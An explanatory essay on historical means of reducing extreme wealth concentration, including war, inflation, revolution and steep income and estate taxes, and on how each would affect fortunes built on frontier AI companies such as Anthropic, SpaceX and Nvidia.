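# Historical tools for reducing extreme wealth, and how they would work on AI fortunes

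## What AI fortunes consist of and how a fortune's share of wealth changes

Governments can reduce very large private fortunes by taxing high incomes, inheritances or wealth itself, redistributing land, breaking up companies, or taking assets into public ownership. Wars, revolutions and inflation have also destroyed fortunes, usually without anyone intending it. Much of what historians and economists know about these episodes comes from the twentieth century, when large fortunes rested on land, factories, banks and government bonds. In 2025 and 2026 politicians and voters returned to the subject, partly because a small number of people had become extremely rich from artificial intelligence (AI).

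An AI fortune is personal wealth held mainly as shares in companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems, or in companies that supply the chips and data centres ("compute") used to train and run them. How a historical tool would work on such a fortune depends on what the fortune consists of and how fast it grows compared with everyone else's wealth.

### Basic terms

Net worth is the market value of everything a person owns, less debts. For the founder of a publicly traded company, it is mostly the number of shares they own multiplied by the latest price. The top wealth share is the part of all private wealth that the richest households hold, usually the top 1 percent. A fortune can grow while its share of wealth falls if other people's wealth grows faster.

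An unrealised gain is a rise in the value of an asset that its owner has not sold, and most income taxes do not apply to it. Someone whose shares rise from $1 million to $10 million owes income tax on the extra $9 million only after selling them, and can meanwhile borrow against the shares and spend the loan.

Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep an asset or a firm in its present use. Suppose a data centre's costs total $10 million a year, including an ordinary return to its investors, and customers pay $15 million because no rival has spare chips. The extra $5 million is rent. In principle, a government could take all of it and the owner would still keep the data centre running.

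Voting control is the power to decide what a company does, normally by electing its board of directors. Each share usually carries one vote, but companies can issue some shares with many votes and others with none. A person's share of the votes can therefore be far larger than their share of the company's value.

### AI fortunes in late 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each in the initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which made the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives a closing value of $1.27 trillion. The higher figure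 is better supported because ABC News' opening and closing values both imply about 18 billion shares.

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million shares, a little over 1 percent of Anthropic, according to the company's filing (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each stake was worth $23 billion at the first day's closing price. Cameron counted some 1.8 billion stock options (rights to buy a share at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average) and 1.1 billion other share awards held by employees, together worth over $270 billion at the same closing price. Founders and staff thus own about a quarter of the company. One outside estimate, based on a model of pay rather than a count, is that 600 early employees have more than $100 million each.

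Elon Musk alone has a much larger fortune. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, listed on 12 June 2026 at $135 a share. He was worth an estimated $813 billion before the listing, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO*, and about $1.1 trillion afterwards, according to Betz and Revell (2026), in *SpaceX makes historic debut; Musk solidifies status as world’s first trillionaire*. Musk owns around 4.76 billion SpaceX shares, including 1.3 billion not yet fully earned, so each $1 change in the share price changes his fortune by several billion dollars. Only part of this fortune comes from AI, because SpaceX launches rockets as well as spending heavily on AI infrastructure, and Musk also holds a large stake in the carmaker Tesla.

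Forbes estimated that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chip designer Nvidia, was worth $133 billion on 1 December. Nvidia's market value was about $3.6 trillion in the second half of November, which suggests that Huang owns a little under 4 percent of the company.

The standard source on wealth across the whole US population is the Federal Reserve's quarterly Distributional Financial Accounts. The newsletter article *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) quotes its figures for the second quarter of 2026. The top 1 percent of households held $60.3 trillion, or 32.5 percent of wealth, up from 22.8 percent when the series began in 1989 and the highest share since then. The bottom half held $4.3 trillion, or 2.3 percent, down from 3.5 percent. The quarter ended in June, so these figures do not yet reflect Anthropic's listing.

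The same figures imply total household wealth of about $185 trillion, of which Musk's fortune is roughly half of 1 percent. The ten richest people on Forbes' December list, all US citizens, together hold $2.8 trillion, less than 5 percent of what the top 1 percent owns. If a government moved all of that to households outside the top 1 percent, the top 1 percent's share of wealth would fall from 32.5 percent to about 31 percent, its level at the end of 2024. Cutting the largest fortunes and lowering the top 1 percent's share are therefore different aims, and a tool can achieve one while barely advancing the other.

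### Mostly unrealised gain

An Anthropic employee with an average option can pay $2.91 for a share that closed at $97.17 on the first day, so about 97 percent of that share's value is gain. *Elon Musk just lost his trillionaire status again after three days* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes an interview in which Musk said the trillion dollars stands for a percentage of several companies and is "not sitting in a bank account". The article also quotes the investor Ray Dalio, who says people have to sell such wealth before they can spend it.

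Anthropic's IPO offered about 5 percent of the company, and the price buyers paid for those shares set the value of the other 95 percent. If the founders all sold at once, they would very probably get a lower price, though nobody knows how much lower. This is a problem for a tax that must be paid in cash, because the owner has to sell shares, borrow against them or hand them over instead. Unlisted companies have no market price, so a tax office has to estimate one.

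### Fast growth and wide swings

The Spokesman-Review (2026) reported that Forbes' annual ranking put Musk's wealth at $839 billion on 1 March 2026, up $497 billion in a year. That is an increase of about 145 percent. The world's billionaires as a group gained $4 trillion, or about 25 percent, and reached $20.1 trillion, though some of that gain came from new people joining the list. Michael Dell, whose company makes servers and other computers, gained around $122 billion in the year to September 2026, which nearly doubled his wealth.

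Then AI shares fell. In October, falling technology shares cut the wealth of the leading billionaires by $273 billion, according to Martignoni's *Las 10 personas más ricas del mundo en noviembre de 2026* (2026). Nvidia dropped 9.3 percent on 5 November, after the Democrats' victories in the US midterm elections raised fears of tighter rules on data centres. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang drops from world’s top 10 richest after Nvidia chips sell-off* (2026) put the day's losses at $185 billion for the world's 500 richest people and $15.1 billion for Huang alone. Over November, Huang lost $44 billion and fell to fourteenth on Forbes' list, as IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang's Fortune Falls $44B* (2026) also reported.

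The table compares changes in five fortunes during November with changes in the share prices behind them. The dollar figures and share prices come from Forbes, as reported in InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). The percentage changes in the fortunes are calculated from the dollar figures.

| Owner | Net worth, 1 December 2026 | Change in November | Change in percent | Change in main shares |
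| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen Huang | $133 billion | −$44 billion | −25% | Nvidia −25% |
| Michael Dell | $194 billion | −$35 billion | −15% | Dell −23% |
| Larry Ellison | $150 billion | −$22 billion | −13% | Oracle −15% |
| Jeff Bezos | $377 billion | +$16 billion | +4% | Amazon +8% |
| Elon Musk | $890 billion | +$22 billion | +3% | SpaceX +2%, Tesla +3% |

Huang's fortune moved exactly with Nvidia's share price, so it must consist almost entirely of Nvidia shares. Dell and Bezos evidently own substantial assets besides their companies' shares. The table also shows that AI shares did not all fall together. Anthropic's shares gained 17 percent on their first day of trading, as US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They lost 8.5 percent the next day.

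Such swings make the valuation date very important. Forbes put Huang's net worth at $199.3 billion on 8 October, according to IANS's *Elon Musk's net worth slips below $1 trillion mark again* (2026). A 3 percent tax on that amount would be $6 billion. By 1 December, his fortune had fallen by a third, so the same bill would have been 4.5 percent of what was left. Musk's net worth first passed $1 trillion in June. Compton's *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune* (2026) reported that it had fallen back below that level less than two weeks later.

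### Control that exceeds the economic stake

Anthropic has five classes of shares. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before listing in the United States, describes a single Class F share held by a company that the seven founders own. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. The founders' ordinary shares amount to about 9 percent of Anthropic's value, so as a group their share of the votes is more than five times their share of the value. New share issues cannot dilute the Class F share. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

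A trust of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the directors through another single share, which also has no economic rights. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will still largely run the company, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

Lichtenberg points out that an Anthropic founder keeps a say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98 percent of his or her shares. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent. A tax could therefore take nearly all of their stake in Anthropic without reducing their control. The details of this arrangement are unusual, but founders of other companies also have voting power out of proportion to their shares. SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before it listed, and Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at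 Meta with less than 15 percent of the shares. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

### Value that rests on expectations, staff and compute

Anthropic's value is mostly a guess about later profits, whereas a landed estate earns something every year whoever owns it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from an amended filing that the company took in $17.0 billion of revenue and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace a year's revenue is $68 billion, and buyers on the first day valued the company at about 26 times that. Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford University, whom Cameron interviewed, called it a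 valuation "that assumes it wins at absolutely everything". If the optimists are right, a good part of the expected profit is economic rent, earned because few firms can build such models. The fortunes will shrink without government action if competition erodes that rent.

AI companies need compute to earn the profits investors expect. Anthropic has committed to buying $895.4 billion of it, about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Much of this money goes to companies whose shares make up other AI fortunes. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic will spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, and that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its stake in Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Investors who lose confidence in one of these companies have reason to doubt the others, and a tax on one of them will fall partly on its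 suppliers and customers.

AI companies also need people. To recruit and keep employees, Anthropic has promised them options and share awards that come to about a sixth of its shares. If a government acquired the company's shares, employees could still resign. No one knows how many would, but the risk is greater than it was with a coal mine or a railway.

### How a fortune's share of wealth changes

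A fortune's share of wealth is the fortune divided by all wealth. Let r be the fortune's yearly return, t the yearly tax on it, and g the growth of all wealth. If the owner spends nothing, the fortune grows by a factor of (1 + r) and the tax then leaves a fraction (1 − t) of it, while total wealth grows by a factor of (1 + g). So:

next year's share = this year's share × (1 + r)(1 − t) / (1 + g)

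The share stays the same when (1 + r)(1 − t) equals 1 + g. Solving for the tax gives:

t = (r − g) / (1 + r)

A $100 billion fortune that earns 7 percent a year grows to $107 billion after one year. If the country's total wealth grows by 4 percent, the fortune would keep the same share of it at $104 billion. A tax that holds the share steady must therefore take $3 billion that year, or 2.8 percent of the $107 billion, and about the same percentage each year after. Without the tax, the share would double in about 24 years.

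If the return is instead 40 percent, the fortune reaches $140 billion, and the tax must take $36 billion to bring it down to $104 billion. This requires an annual tax of about 26 percent on the entire fortune. A 3 percent tax would barely slow the growth of the fortune's share of wealth, which would double in 2.6 years, compared with 2.3 years without a tax.

In the slow case, the tax takes 43 percent of the year's gain ($3 billion of $7 billion). In the fast case, it takes 90 percent ($36 billion of $40 billion). A tax on gains automatically collects more when returns are high, but to hold a fast-growing fortune's share of wealth steady, it would still need a rate that few governments have charged on anything, and it would have to cover unrealised gains.

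Federal Reserve figures that Herbst quotes allow a rough check. From the end of 2024 to mid-2026, the wealth of the top 1 percent grew by about 14.4 percent a year and all household wealth by about 10.6 percent, without adjusting for inflation. With these rates, the formula gives a tax of about 3.3 percent a year on the whole group's wealth to hold its share steady. The 14.4 percent reflects new saving and households entering and leaving the top 1 percent, as well as returns on existing wealth. Still, a yearly tax of a few percent is the right order of magnitude for the group, though far too small for the members whose wealth is growing fastest.

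Returns of 40 percent cannot go on indefinitely. If total wealth grew at 4 percent a year, a fortune that began at half of 1 percent of it, as Musk's roughly is, would make up all wealth after about eighteen years. Well before then, the fortune's growth would account for much of the growth in total wealth, so the two rates would have to converge. A fortune's share can also fall without any tax. If a fortune gains 40 percent one year and loses 25 percent the next, it ends up 5 percent larger, while total wealth is up 8 percent, so its share falls slightly. With a 26 percent wealth tax in both years, the share would fall by nearly half. A tax rate suited to a boom is very severe in a slump, and nobody knows which is coming.

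### What a tool can act on

A tool can act on the size of a fortune, on its growth, or on the control and influence it gives. A one-off cut reduces the size but not the rate of return, r, so its effect wears off faster when r is higher. If a government took half of a fortune once, the fortune's share of wealth would recover in about 24 years at a 7 percent return, and in a little over two years at 40 percent.

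A government can slow a fortune's growth by taxing the fortune every year, or by reducing the company's expected profits, which lowers r. Reducing expected profits shrinks even unrealised gains, because the share price falls as soon as investors believe the change is coming. Fear of new rules alone caused Huang's loss on 5 November.

The formula does not include control of the company. A founder who sold 3 percent of his or her remaining Anthropic shares every year to pay a tax would take about 128 years to get down to 2 percent of the original holding. At 26 percent a year, it would take about 13 years. Until then, the founder would keep a say over 50.1 percent of the votes, if shares sold for tax count in the same way as shares given away. A government that objects more to founders' power than to their money has to change the voting rules, the ownership of the company or how its owners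 can influence politics.

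## War, revolution and inflation

Between about 1914 and 1980, the richest 1 percent in most Western countries lost more than half of their share of private wealth. The same period included two world wars, several revolutions and some of the worst inflation on record, and historians disagree about how much of the decline these events caused. If only catastrophes can reduce top wealth shares, the peaceful tools that governments now debate will probably achieve little.

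### How far top wealth shares fell

In Britain, the top 1 percent held around 70 percent of personal wealth before the First World War and less than 20 percent by the early 1980s. *Top wealth shares in the UK over more than a century* (Alvaredo, Atkinson and Morelli, 2018) finds that Britain went from having more concentrated wealth than the United States to having less. In France and Sweden, the top 1 percent's share fell from more than 50 percent to less than 20 percent. The American share fell from a little under half to about a quarter in the late 1970s.

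*Wealth and History* (Waldenström 2021) compares these four countries with Germany and Spain, and puts the share at roughly 50 to 70 percent around 1910 and 20 to 30 percent in the 1970s. Since then the share has stayed low in Europe and risen in the United States. The figures come largely from tax records, which miss hidden wealth. Adding estimates of money in tax havens raises Sweden's recent share from 18–22 percent to 22–26 percent, but does not erase the long decline.

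Losses at the top and gains below it could each have produced a fall of this size, and historians disagree about how much each contributed. Suppose the top 1 percent owns $60 of every $100. Its share would fall to 20 percent if it lost five-sixths of its wealth, leaving it with $10 while everyone else kept $40. Its share would also fall to 20 percent if it kept its $60 while everyone else's wealth grew sixfold, to $240. If the top lost half its wealth and everyone else's tripled, the top would have $30 out of $150, again 20 percent.

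### How violence cut fortunes

In the Second World War, France lost two-thirds of its capital stock, and Japan lost a quarter of its housing and 80 percent of its merchant ships, according to *Inequality*, a VoxEU column by the Stanford historian Walter Scheidel. A small part of the population owned most of the capital and so bore most of the loss. The value of the largest 0.01 percent of French estates fell by two-thirds during the war. War and revolution also cut owners off from investments abroad. In 1918, the Bolshevik government repudiated the tsarist state's bonds, many of which belonged to French savers.

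Inflation destroys the value of claims fixed in money, such as bonds and bank deposits. Consumer prices in Japan rose to 54 times their earlier level between 1944 and 1948, so someone who held 1,000 yen in government bonds over that period could buy at the end only what 19 yen had bought at the start. The government, as the debtor, gained what its bondholders lost. Land, buildings and shares are safer because their prices and the income from them can rise with other prices.

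Wartime governments often froze rents, capped dividends and raised taxes steeply. When other prices multiply during a rent freeze, a landlord keeps the building but the rent loses most of its value. Revolutionary governments took the property itself. In Poland, the top 1 percent's share of income more than halved between 1935 and 1947, during war and the start of communist rule, and halved again by 1955.

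By most counts, the Second World War killed more than 60 million people, the great majority of whom had no fortune. In Japan, average income per adult did not pass its 1938 level again until the late 1950s. Scheidel (2017), in *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, writes that the most far-reaching communist revolutions eventually caused as much death and misery as the world wars.

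### The dispute over causes

Scheidel argues that only four things have ever levelled wealth and income on a large scale: wars that mobilise whole societies, revolutions that transform them, the collapse of states, and plagues. Most wars do not level wealth, because the winners of a war of conquest get richer, and most uprisings do not either. In his reading, democracy does not reduce inequality by itself, economic crises have only brief effects, and land reform works best under the threat of violence. The most promising peaceful case is Latin America, where income inequality fell modestly in the early 2000s.

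The French economist Thomas Piketty also gives war a large role, but puts more weight on the policies that followed. In his account, wealth tends to concentrate when the return on capital exceeds economic growth, as it did in nineteenth-century Europe. The world wars destroyed capital and pushed returns below growth, and high taxes then kept the old fortunes from growing back.

Waldenström thinks both accounts overemphasise what the rich lost. Around 1910, private wealth consisted mainly of farm estates and businesses, which few people owned. Since 1950, housing and pension savings have grown from about 25 percent of private wealth to about 75 percent, and ordinary households own a large part of them. He attributes most of the equalisation to new wealth among people below the top.

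The timing of the fall in top incomes favours Scheidel. In France, 92 percent of the decline in the top 1 percent's income share between 1938 and the early 1980s had happened by 1945. The figure was three-quarters in Canada and more than half in the United States. The top 1 percent's share of wealth fell more slowly, by about a third on average between 1914 and 1945 in seven countries affected by the wars. A country that started at 60 percent would have reached 40 percent by 1945 and 20 percent by the 1970s, so roughly half of the fall happened in peacetime. Scheidel credits much of this peacetime fall to taxes, unions and welfare states that grew out of the wars, which brings him close to Piketty's view.

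Neutral countries are harder for Scheidel to explain. Sweden fought in neither world war, yet its top wealth share fell about as far as in the countries that did. According to VoxEU, Sweden is also the only country with relevant data where top incomes did not fall much faster during the Second World War than afterwards. Scheidel replies that the wars and the fear of communism changed policy in neutral countries too. This is plausible, but it makes his thesis very hard to test, because both affected almost every rich country. Latin America, which the war largely spared, offers the thesis some support, since it saw no comparable levelling and inequality rose in Argentina. Spain stayed out of both world wars but had a devastating civil war, so it is not a clean comparison.

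The composition of wealth supports Waldenström's account, but mainly after 1950, when mass home ownership developed. Until then, the share of the top 1 percent fell while the share of the top 10 percent as a whole stayed fairly stable, so what the top 1 percent lost must have gone largely to the next 9 percent. That group included well-paid employees who already had some savings.

Waldenström also disputes how much capital there was to destroy. Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimated that private wealth in Britain before 1914 was worth about seven years of national income; a newer estimate is four and a half. In the older series, British wealth fell by more than three years of national income between 1913 and 1920, but the series switched to a different source in 1920, which may explain part of the fall. These figures measure total wealth, not who owned it, so the richest could still have lost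 heavily even if the prewar total was smaller.

No one has isolated the effect of war from everything else that changed, as Waldenström acknowledges. The evidence fits an account in which shocks quickly shrank the largest fortunes, and decades of saving by other people then did at least as much to lower the richest people's share of wealth. The two causes also overlap. Workers could buy homes because they had secure jobs and rising pay, partly because of unions and policies that the wars had strengthened.

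### Japan

Japan has taxed incomes since 1887, so its tax records cover an unusually long period. In *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886–2005*, Moriguchi and Saez used them to estimate that the top 1 percent of adults received between 14 and 20 percent of all income before the Second World War. Their share fell from 20 percent in 1938 to 6.4 percent in 1945, then stayed at around 8 percent for the rest of the century. The share of the top 0.01 percent fell proportionally more, from 3.8 percent to 0.6 percent. The war had little effect on the share of the 4 percent just below the top 1 percent.

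About half of the top group's income before the war came from rents, interest and dividends, and from 1938 Japan's military government restricted all three. It capped dividends, which had normally exceeded 10 percent of a company's equity, at 8 percent in 1940 and 5 percent by 1945. It also controlled rents, strengthened tenants' rights and limited executives' bonuses. Inflation and heavy taxes also hurt the rich. Allied bombing destroyed half of Tokyo's built-up area, where many of the richest people lived, but the main raids began only in February 1945. Top incomes had already been falling for years, so most of the levelling does not seem to have depended on the bombing.

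The American occupation that followed forced landlords to sell farmland to their tenants, taxed large properties heavily and broke up the *zaibatsu*, the family-controlled business groups. Top income shares did not fall further in these years, but large fortunes shrank. Between 1936 and 1949, the average value of the largest 0.01 percent of estates fell by a factor of 140 after inflation, while that of estates in the lower half of the top 1 percent fell by a factor of 18.

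Moriguchi and Saez argue that the reforms' main effect was to keep the fortunes from returning later. Japan's earlier history supports this. Top income shares also fell during the war with Russia in 1904–05, the First World War and the Depression, but recovered immediately each time. After 1950 they did not recover, even though average incomes grew sixfold between 1955 and 1973. The top income tax rate stayed between 60 and 75 percent until the late 1980s, and the top estate tax rate exceeded 70 percent. Companies also relied more on bank loans, paid lower dividends and promoted their managers from within. It is not possible to say how much each change contributed.

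Japan's post-war tax records omit some capital income. To check whether this could explain the fall in the top 1 percent's income share, Moriguchi and Saez assigned all dividends and interest to that group. Its share in 1999 would then have been 10.6 percent instead of 7.8 percent, still well below a typical pre-war figure of 16 percent. Their main series also leaves out capital gains. That matters less for pre-war Japan, where shareholders received most profits as dividends, than it would for AI founders, whose wealth is nearly all capital gains. A similar series for the United States today would include very little of an AI fortune.

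### Whether elite families recovered

Enslaved people made up about half of all wealth in the American South before the Civil War. Emancipation ended their owners' claims, almost everywhere without compensation. Because the people they had enslaved gained their freedom, the "wealth" that disappeared was no loss to society as a whole. The war killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Between 1860 and 1870, wealth fell by 38 percent for the median white Southern household and by 75 percent at the 90th percentile.

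*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) follows these families through the census, tracing around 200,000 white household heads from 1860 to 1870 and 350,000 sons to 1900. It compares families that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Because census takers recorded slaveholders in a separate list that is hard to match by name, the main comparison uses surnames common among slaveholders in each county. The results imply that slaveholders had about 38 percent less wealth in 1870 than equally rich families without slaves.

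In the version published in 2021, Ager and colleagues conclude that the slaveholders' sons had "almost entirely recovered" by 1900 and that the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. Marriage probably helped, since the sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, including some that had lost less. The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the figures for sons are estimates based on their occupations and where they lived.

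The study supports only a limited conclusion because most planters kept their land, so it measures the loss of one kind of property rather than of everything they owned. It also compares Southerners with other Southerners. Compared with Northern families that had been equally rich in 1860, the sons still showed about a quarter of their fathers' losses in 1900, and the grandsons about a tenth in 1940.

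China's Communist revolution took far more from the old elite, including its land. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) combines archival records with recent census and survey data to compare people by their grandparents' position before the revolution. The revolution levelled the generation in between, but the grandchildren of the old elite earn about 16 percent more than other people and have about 11 percent more years of schooling. The paper attributes this to values and skills passed down within families, and to surviving ties between relatives.

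The fall of the Ming dynasty in 1644 seems to have had a similar effect. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) uses family genealogies to study it. Elite families lost influence at once, but their descendants regained it under the next dynasty, partly by preparing for civil service examinations. The regions that suffered the most destruction did not recover in the same way.

These studies track families' relative positions, and a family can return to the top of a more equal society without regaining its old fortune. An income advantage of 16 percent is far smaller than a landlord's advantage over a tenant. In Japan, the largest estates were still smaller in 2005 than in 1936 after adjusting for inflation, although output per person had grown tenfold.

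### What carries over to AI fortunes

Inflation would do little lasting harm to fortunes made of shares. If all prices double, a company's revenue and costs roughly double too, so its share price eventually doubles and the shares keep their purchasing power. A founder who has borrowed against those shares gains, because inflation halves the real value of the debt. Savers with money in the bank would lose, so inflation could easily raise the richest people's share of wealth.

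In Japan, shares fell from 26 percent of large estates in 1935 to 5 percent in 1950, a steeper fall than bonds and deposits had. But the dividend caps, property taxes and confiscations of those years explain this better than rising prices do. Inflation itself is less dangerous to AI shares than the high interest rates a central bank may use to fight it. Much of their value rests on profits that investors expect many years from now, and those profits are worth less today when safe investments pay more.

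Japan's cap on dividends cut shareholders' incomes at once, because they lived partly on dividends. A temporary cap would hardly affect AI founders, who can sell shares or borrow against them. A permanent one would lower the share price, because investors would no longer expect the company to pay out its profits.

A crash can shrink AI fortunes quickly, as the fall in AI shares in late 2026 showed, but it gives nothing to anyone else. Suppose the top 1 percent owns $60 trillion and all other households own $125 trillion, close to the current American figures. If a crash costs the top 1 percent $7 trillion and everyone else $3 trillion, the top share falls from 32.4 to 30.3 percent, but most people are poorer. Wartime damage to data centres would have a similar effect. The Japanese record suggests that the fortunes would come back unless something else changed.

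Building up the wealth of other households avoids these losses but is slow. To bring the top 1 percent's share of American wealth down from 32.5 to 25 percent, the wealth of all other households would have to grow 44 percent relative to that of the top 1 percent. If it grew 2 percent a year faster, this would take almost 19 years. At present, the wealth of the top 1 percent is growing faster.

It also depends on wages, because most households can save only from what they earn. Waldenström finds that the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work, stayed at around 80 percent in Britain and the United States during the twentieth century. Workers could therefore buy homes and build up pensions as the economy grew. If AI did much of their work and the labour share fell to 60 percent, national income would have to grow by a third to keep total pay the same.

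## High taxes on top incomes and inheritances

In Japan, high taxes seem to have helped keep the old fortunes from returning after the war. Some economists argue the same about the United States, where the top rates of income tax and estate tax (a tax on what a person leaves at death) both exceeded 75 percent in the mid-twentieth century. American governments have since cut both rates, and neither tax now applies to much of an AI fortune.

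### How each tax slows a fortune

An income tax reduces what an owner can reinvest. Suppose a $100 million fortune earns 7 percent a year in dividends and interest, in a country where total wealth grows by 4 percent a year. Without a tax, an owner who spends $1 million a year adds $6 million to the fortune, and its share of total wealth rises. With a 70 percent tax, the owner keeps only $2.1 million of the income. Even if the owner spends nothing, the fortune's share of total wealth then halves in about 38 years.

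An estate tax leaves the yearly return alone and takes part of the fortune once a generation. Suppose the owner of a fortune dies every 40 years and the estate tax rate is T. The yearly tax t that would leave the same amount after 40 years is:

t = 1 − (1 − T)^(1/40)

An estate tax of 40 percent, the top US rate today, is equivalent to a yearly tax of about 1.3 percent. A rate of 77 percent, the top rate from the 1940s to the 1970s, is equivalent to about 3.6 percent a year. A fortune that earns 7 percent a year keeps a steady share of wealth if it is taxed at 2.8 percent a year, so the old rate was high enough to stop its share from growing and the present one is not. Neither rate would do much to limit a fortune growing by 40 percent a year. Its share would recover from a 77 percent estate tax in about five years, and from a 40 percent one in less than two.

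### Top rates from the 1910s to the 1970s

The modern US income tax began in 1913 with a top rate of 7 percent. The top rate reached 77 percent in 1918, fell to about 25 percent in the late 1920s, and rose to 63 percent in 1932 and 94 percent in 1944. It was about 91 percent for most of the 1950s, and 70 percent from the mid-1960s until 1981. The top estate tax rate rose from 10 percent in 1916 to 77 percent by 1942, and stayed there until 1976 (Kopczuk and Saez 2004, *Top Wealth Shares in the United States, 1916-2000*).

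British rates were even higher. The top rate on income was about 8 percent before the First World War, more than 50 percent at the end of it and 97.5 percent during the Second. In the late 1970s it was 83 percent on earnings and 98 percent on investment income. The duty on the largest estates rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent in 1919 and 80 percent in 1949. Both countries made many of their increases during wars, when voters accepted them more readily.

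Few people paid the top rates. In the 1950s, the 91 percent US rate applied only to a single person's income above $200,000, which is more than $2 million in today's money. Over time, the estate tax applied to smaller estates, because Congress left the exemption at $60,000 for more than thirty years while prices rose. According to Kopczuk and Saez, freezing the brackets in this way increased the tax burden more than rate changes.

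The rich could also take their income in forms that the top rate did not apply to. From the 1940s to the late 1960s, the US tax on long-term capital gains was usually no more than 25 percent. Suppose a company earned $100 for its owner and paid half of it in corporate tax. If it paid out the other $50 as a dividend, an owner in the 91 percent bracket kept $4.50. If it reinvested the $50 and its shares rose by the same amount, the owner could sell them and keep $37.50, or hold on to them and owe nothing yet. Shareholders had more trouble escaping the corporate tax, which rose from about 10 percent before the Second World War to over 50 percent during it.

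### Evidence that the taxes lowered top wealth shares

Kopczuk and Saez estimated American wealth shares from estate tax returns by treating the people who die each year as a sample of the living. If one in fifty people of a given age and sex dies in a year, each estate in that group represents fifty living people. They also adjusted for the rich living longer. On this measure, which counts individuals rather than households, the top 1 percent owned close to 40 percent of wealth before the Depression and about 22.5 percent by 1949. Most of the loss was at the very top. The top 0.01 percent's share fell from 10 to 4 percent, while the share of the lower half of the top 1 percent barely changed.

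High taxes cannot explain how the fall began. The top 1 percent's share of wealth dropped by more than ten percentage points between 1930 and 1932, when stock prices were collapsing and the big tax increases had hardly started. But taxes may help explain why the share did not recover later. Between 1949 and 1965, corporate stock grew from about 12 percent of household wealth to almost 30 percent. The rich owned a disproportionate part of that stock, yet the top 1 percent's share of wealth rose only to about 25 percent. Piketty and Saez (2003), in *Income Inequality in the United States, 1913–1998*, had found that top capital incomes also failed to recover, and argued that steep income and estate taxes may have prevented a recovery. Kopczuk and Saez find this persuasive but say that they cannot prove it.

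Other changes in the same decades could have had the same effect. New Deal laws made it harder for bankers to control industrial companies, and the government enforced antitrust law more strictly. Many more people went to college and built up savings. Wealthy couples also seem to have divided their property more evenly. Women's share of the richest 0.5 percent rose from around 25 percent early in the century to 45 percent in the 1990s, so the wealth of rich families may have fallen less than that of rich individuals.

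Hidden wealth is a less convincing explanation. Some rich people put assets into trusts, legal arrangements that hold property for someone else's benefit, and these assets can be missing from estate tax returns. Kopczuk and Saez used the income that trusts paid out to estimate that trusts held about 3.5 percent of all personal wealth in 1936 and 1.4 percent in 1997. That share is too small to account for the fall, and it shrank when it would have had to grow. Audits of estate tax returns found under-reporting of about 10 percent in 1940–41 and 2 to 4 percent in later decades.

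The period after the rates came down is harder to interpret. By 1988 the top income tax rate was 28 percent and the top estate tax rate 55 percent, but Kopczuk and Saez found almost no rise in top wealth shares between then and 2000. If the figures are right, this counts against the tax explanation. Kopczuk (2014), in *What Do We Know About Evolution of Top Wealth Shares*, later warned that estate-based estimates may not allow enough for falling death rates, and that the other methods also have problems. The Federal Reserve's figures, however, show a large rise since 1989. Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, calculate that roughly the 400 richest Americans owned 0.9 percent of household wealth in 1982 and 4.1 percent in 2025. The rise followed the tax cuts but also coincided with a long boom in technology shares, so the timing alone cannot show how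 much each contributed.

### What the richest Americans pay now

Balkir and colleagues matched the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their personal and business tax returns, apparently the first such match in any country. No one has done the same for the 1950s, so the rates the richest people actually paid then are uncertain.

The study compares taxes with economic income, which includes an owner's share of company profits even if the company keeps them. In 2018–20, the richest 400 paid 24 percent of this income in taxes of all kinds. The whole population paid 30 percent, and people with the highest earnings from work paid 45 percent. Personal income tax took about 11 percent of the richest group's economic income, partly because the listed companies they owned paid out 19 percent of their profits as dividends.

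The economist David Splinter disputes the comparison. In a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025), he adjusts for families who file several tax returns, double-counted income and missing taxes, and finds that the richest 400 pay a rate 13 percentage points above the overall one. The dispute matters more for whether the system is fair than for how fast fortunes grow. Balkir and colleagues estimate that all taxes on the group took 1.3 percent of its wealth a year in 2018–20, down from 2.7 percent in 2010–13.

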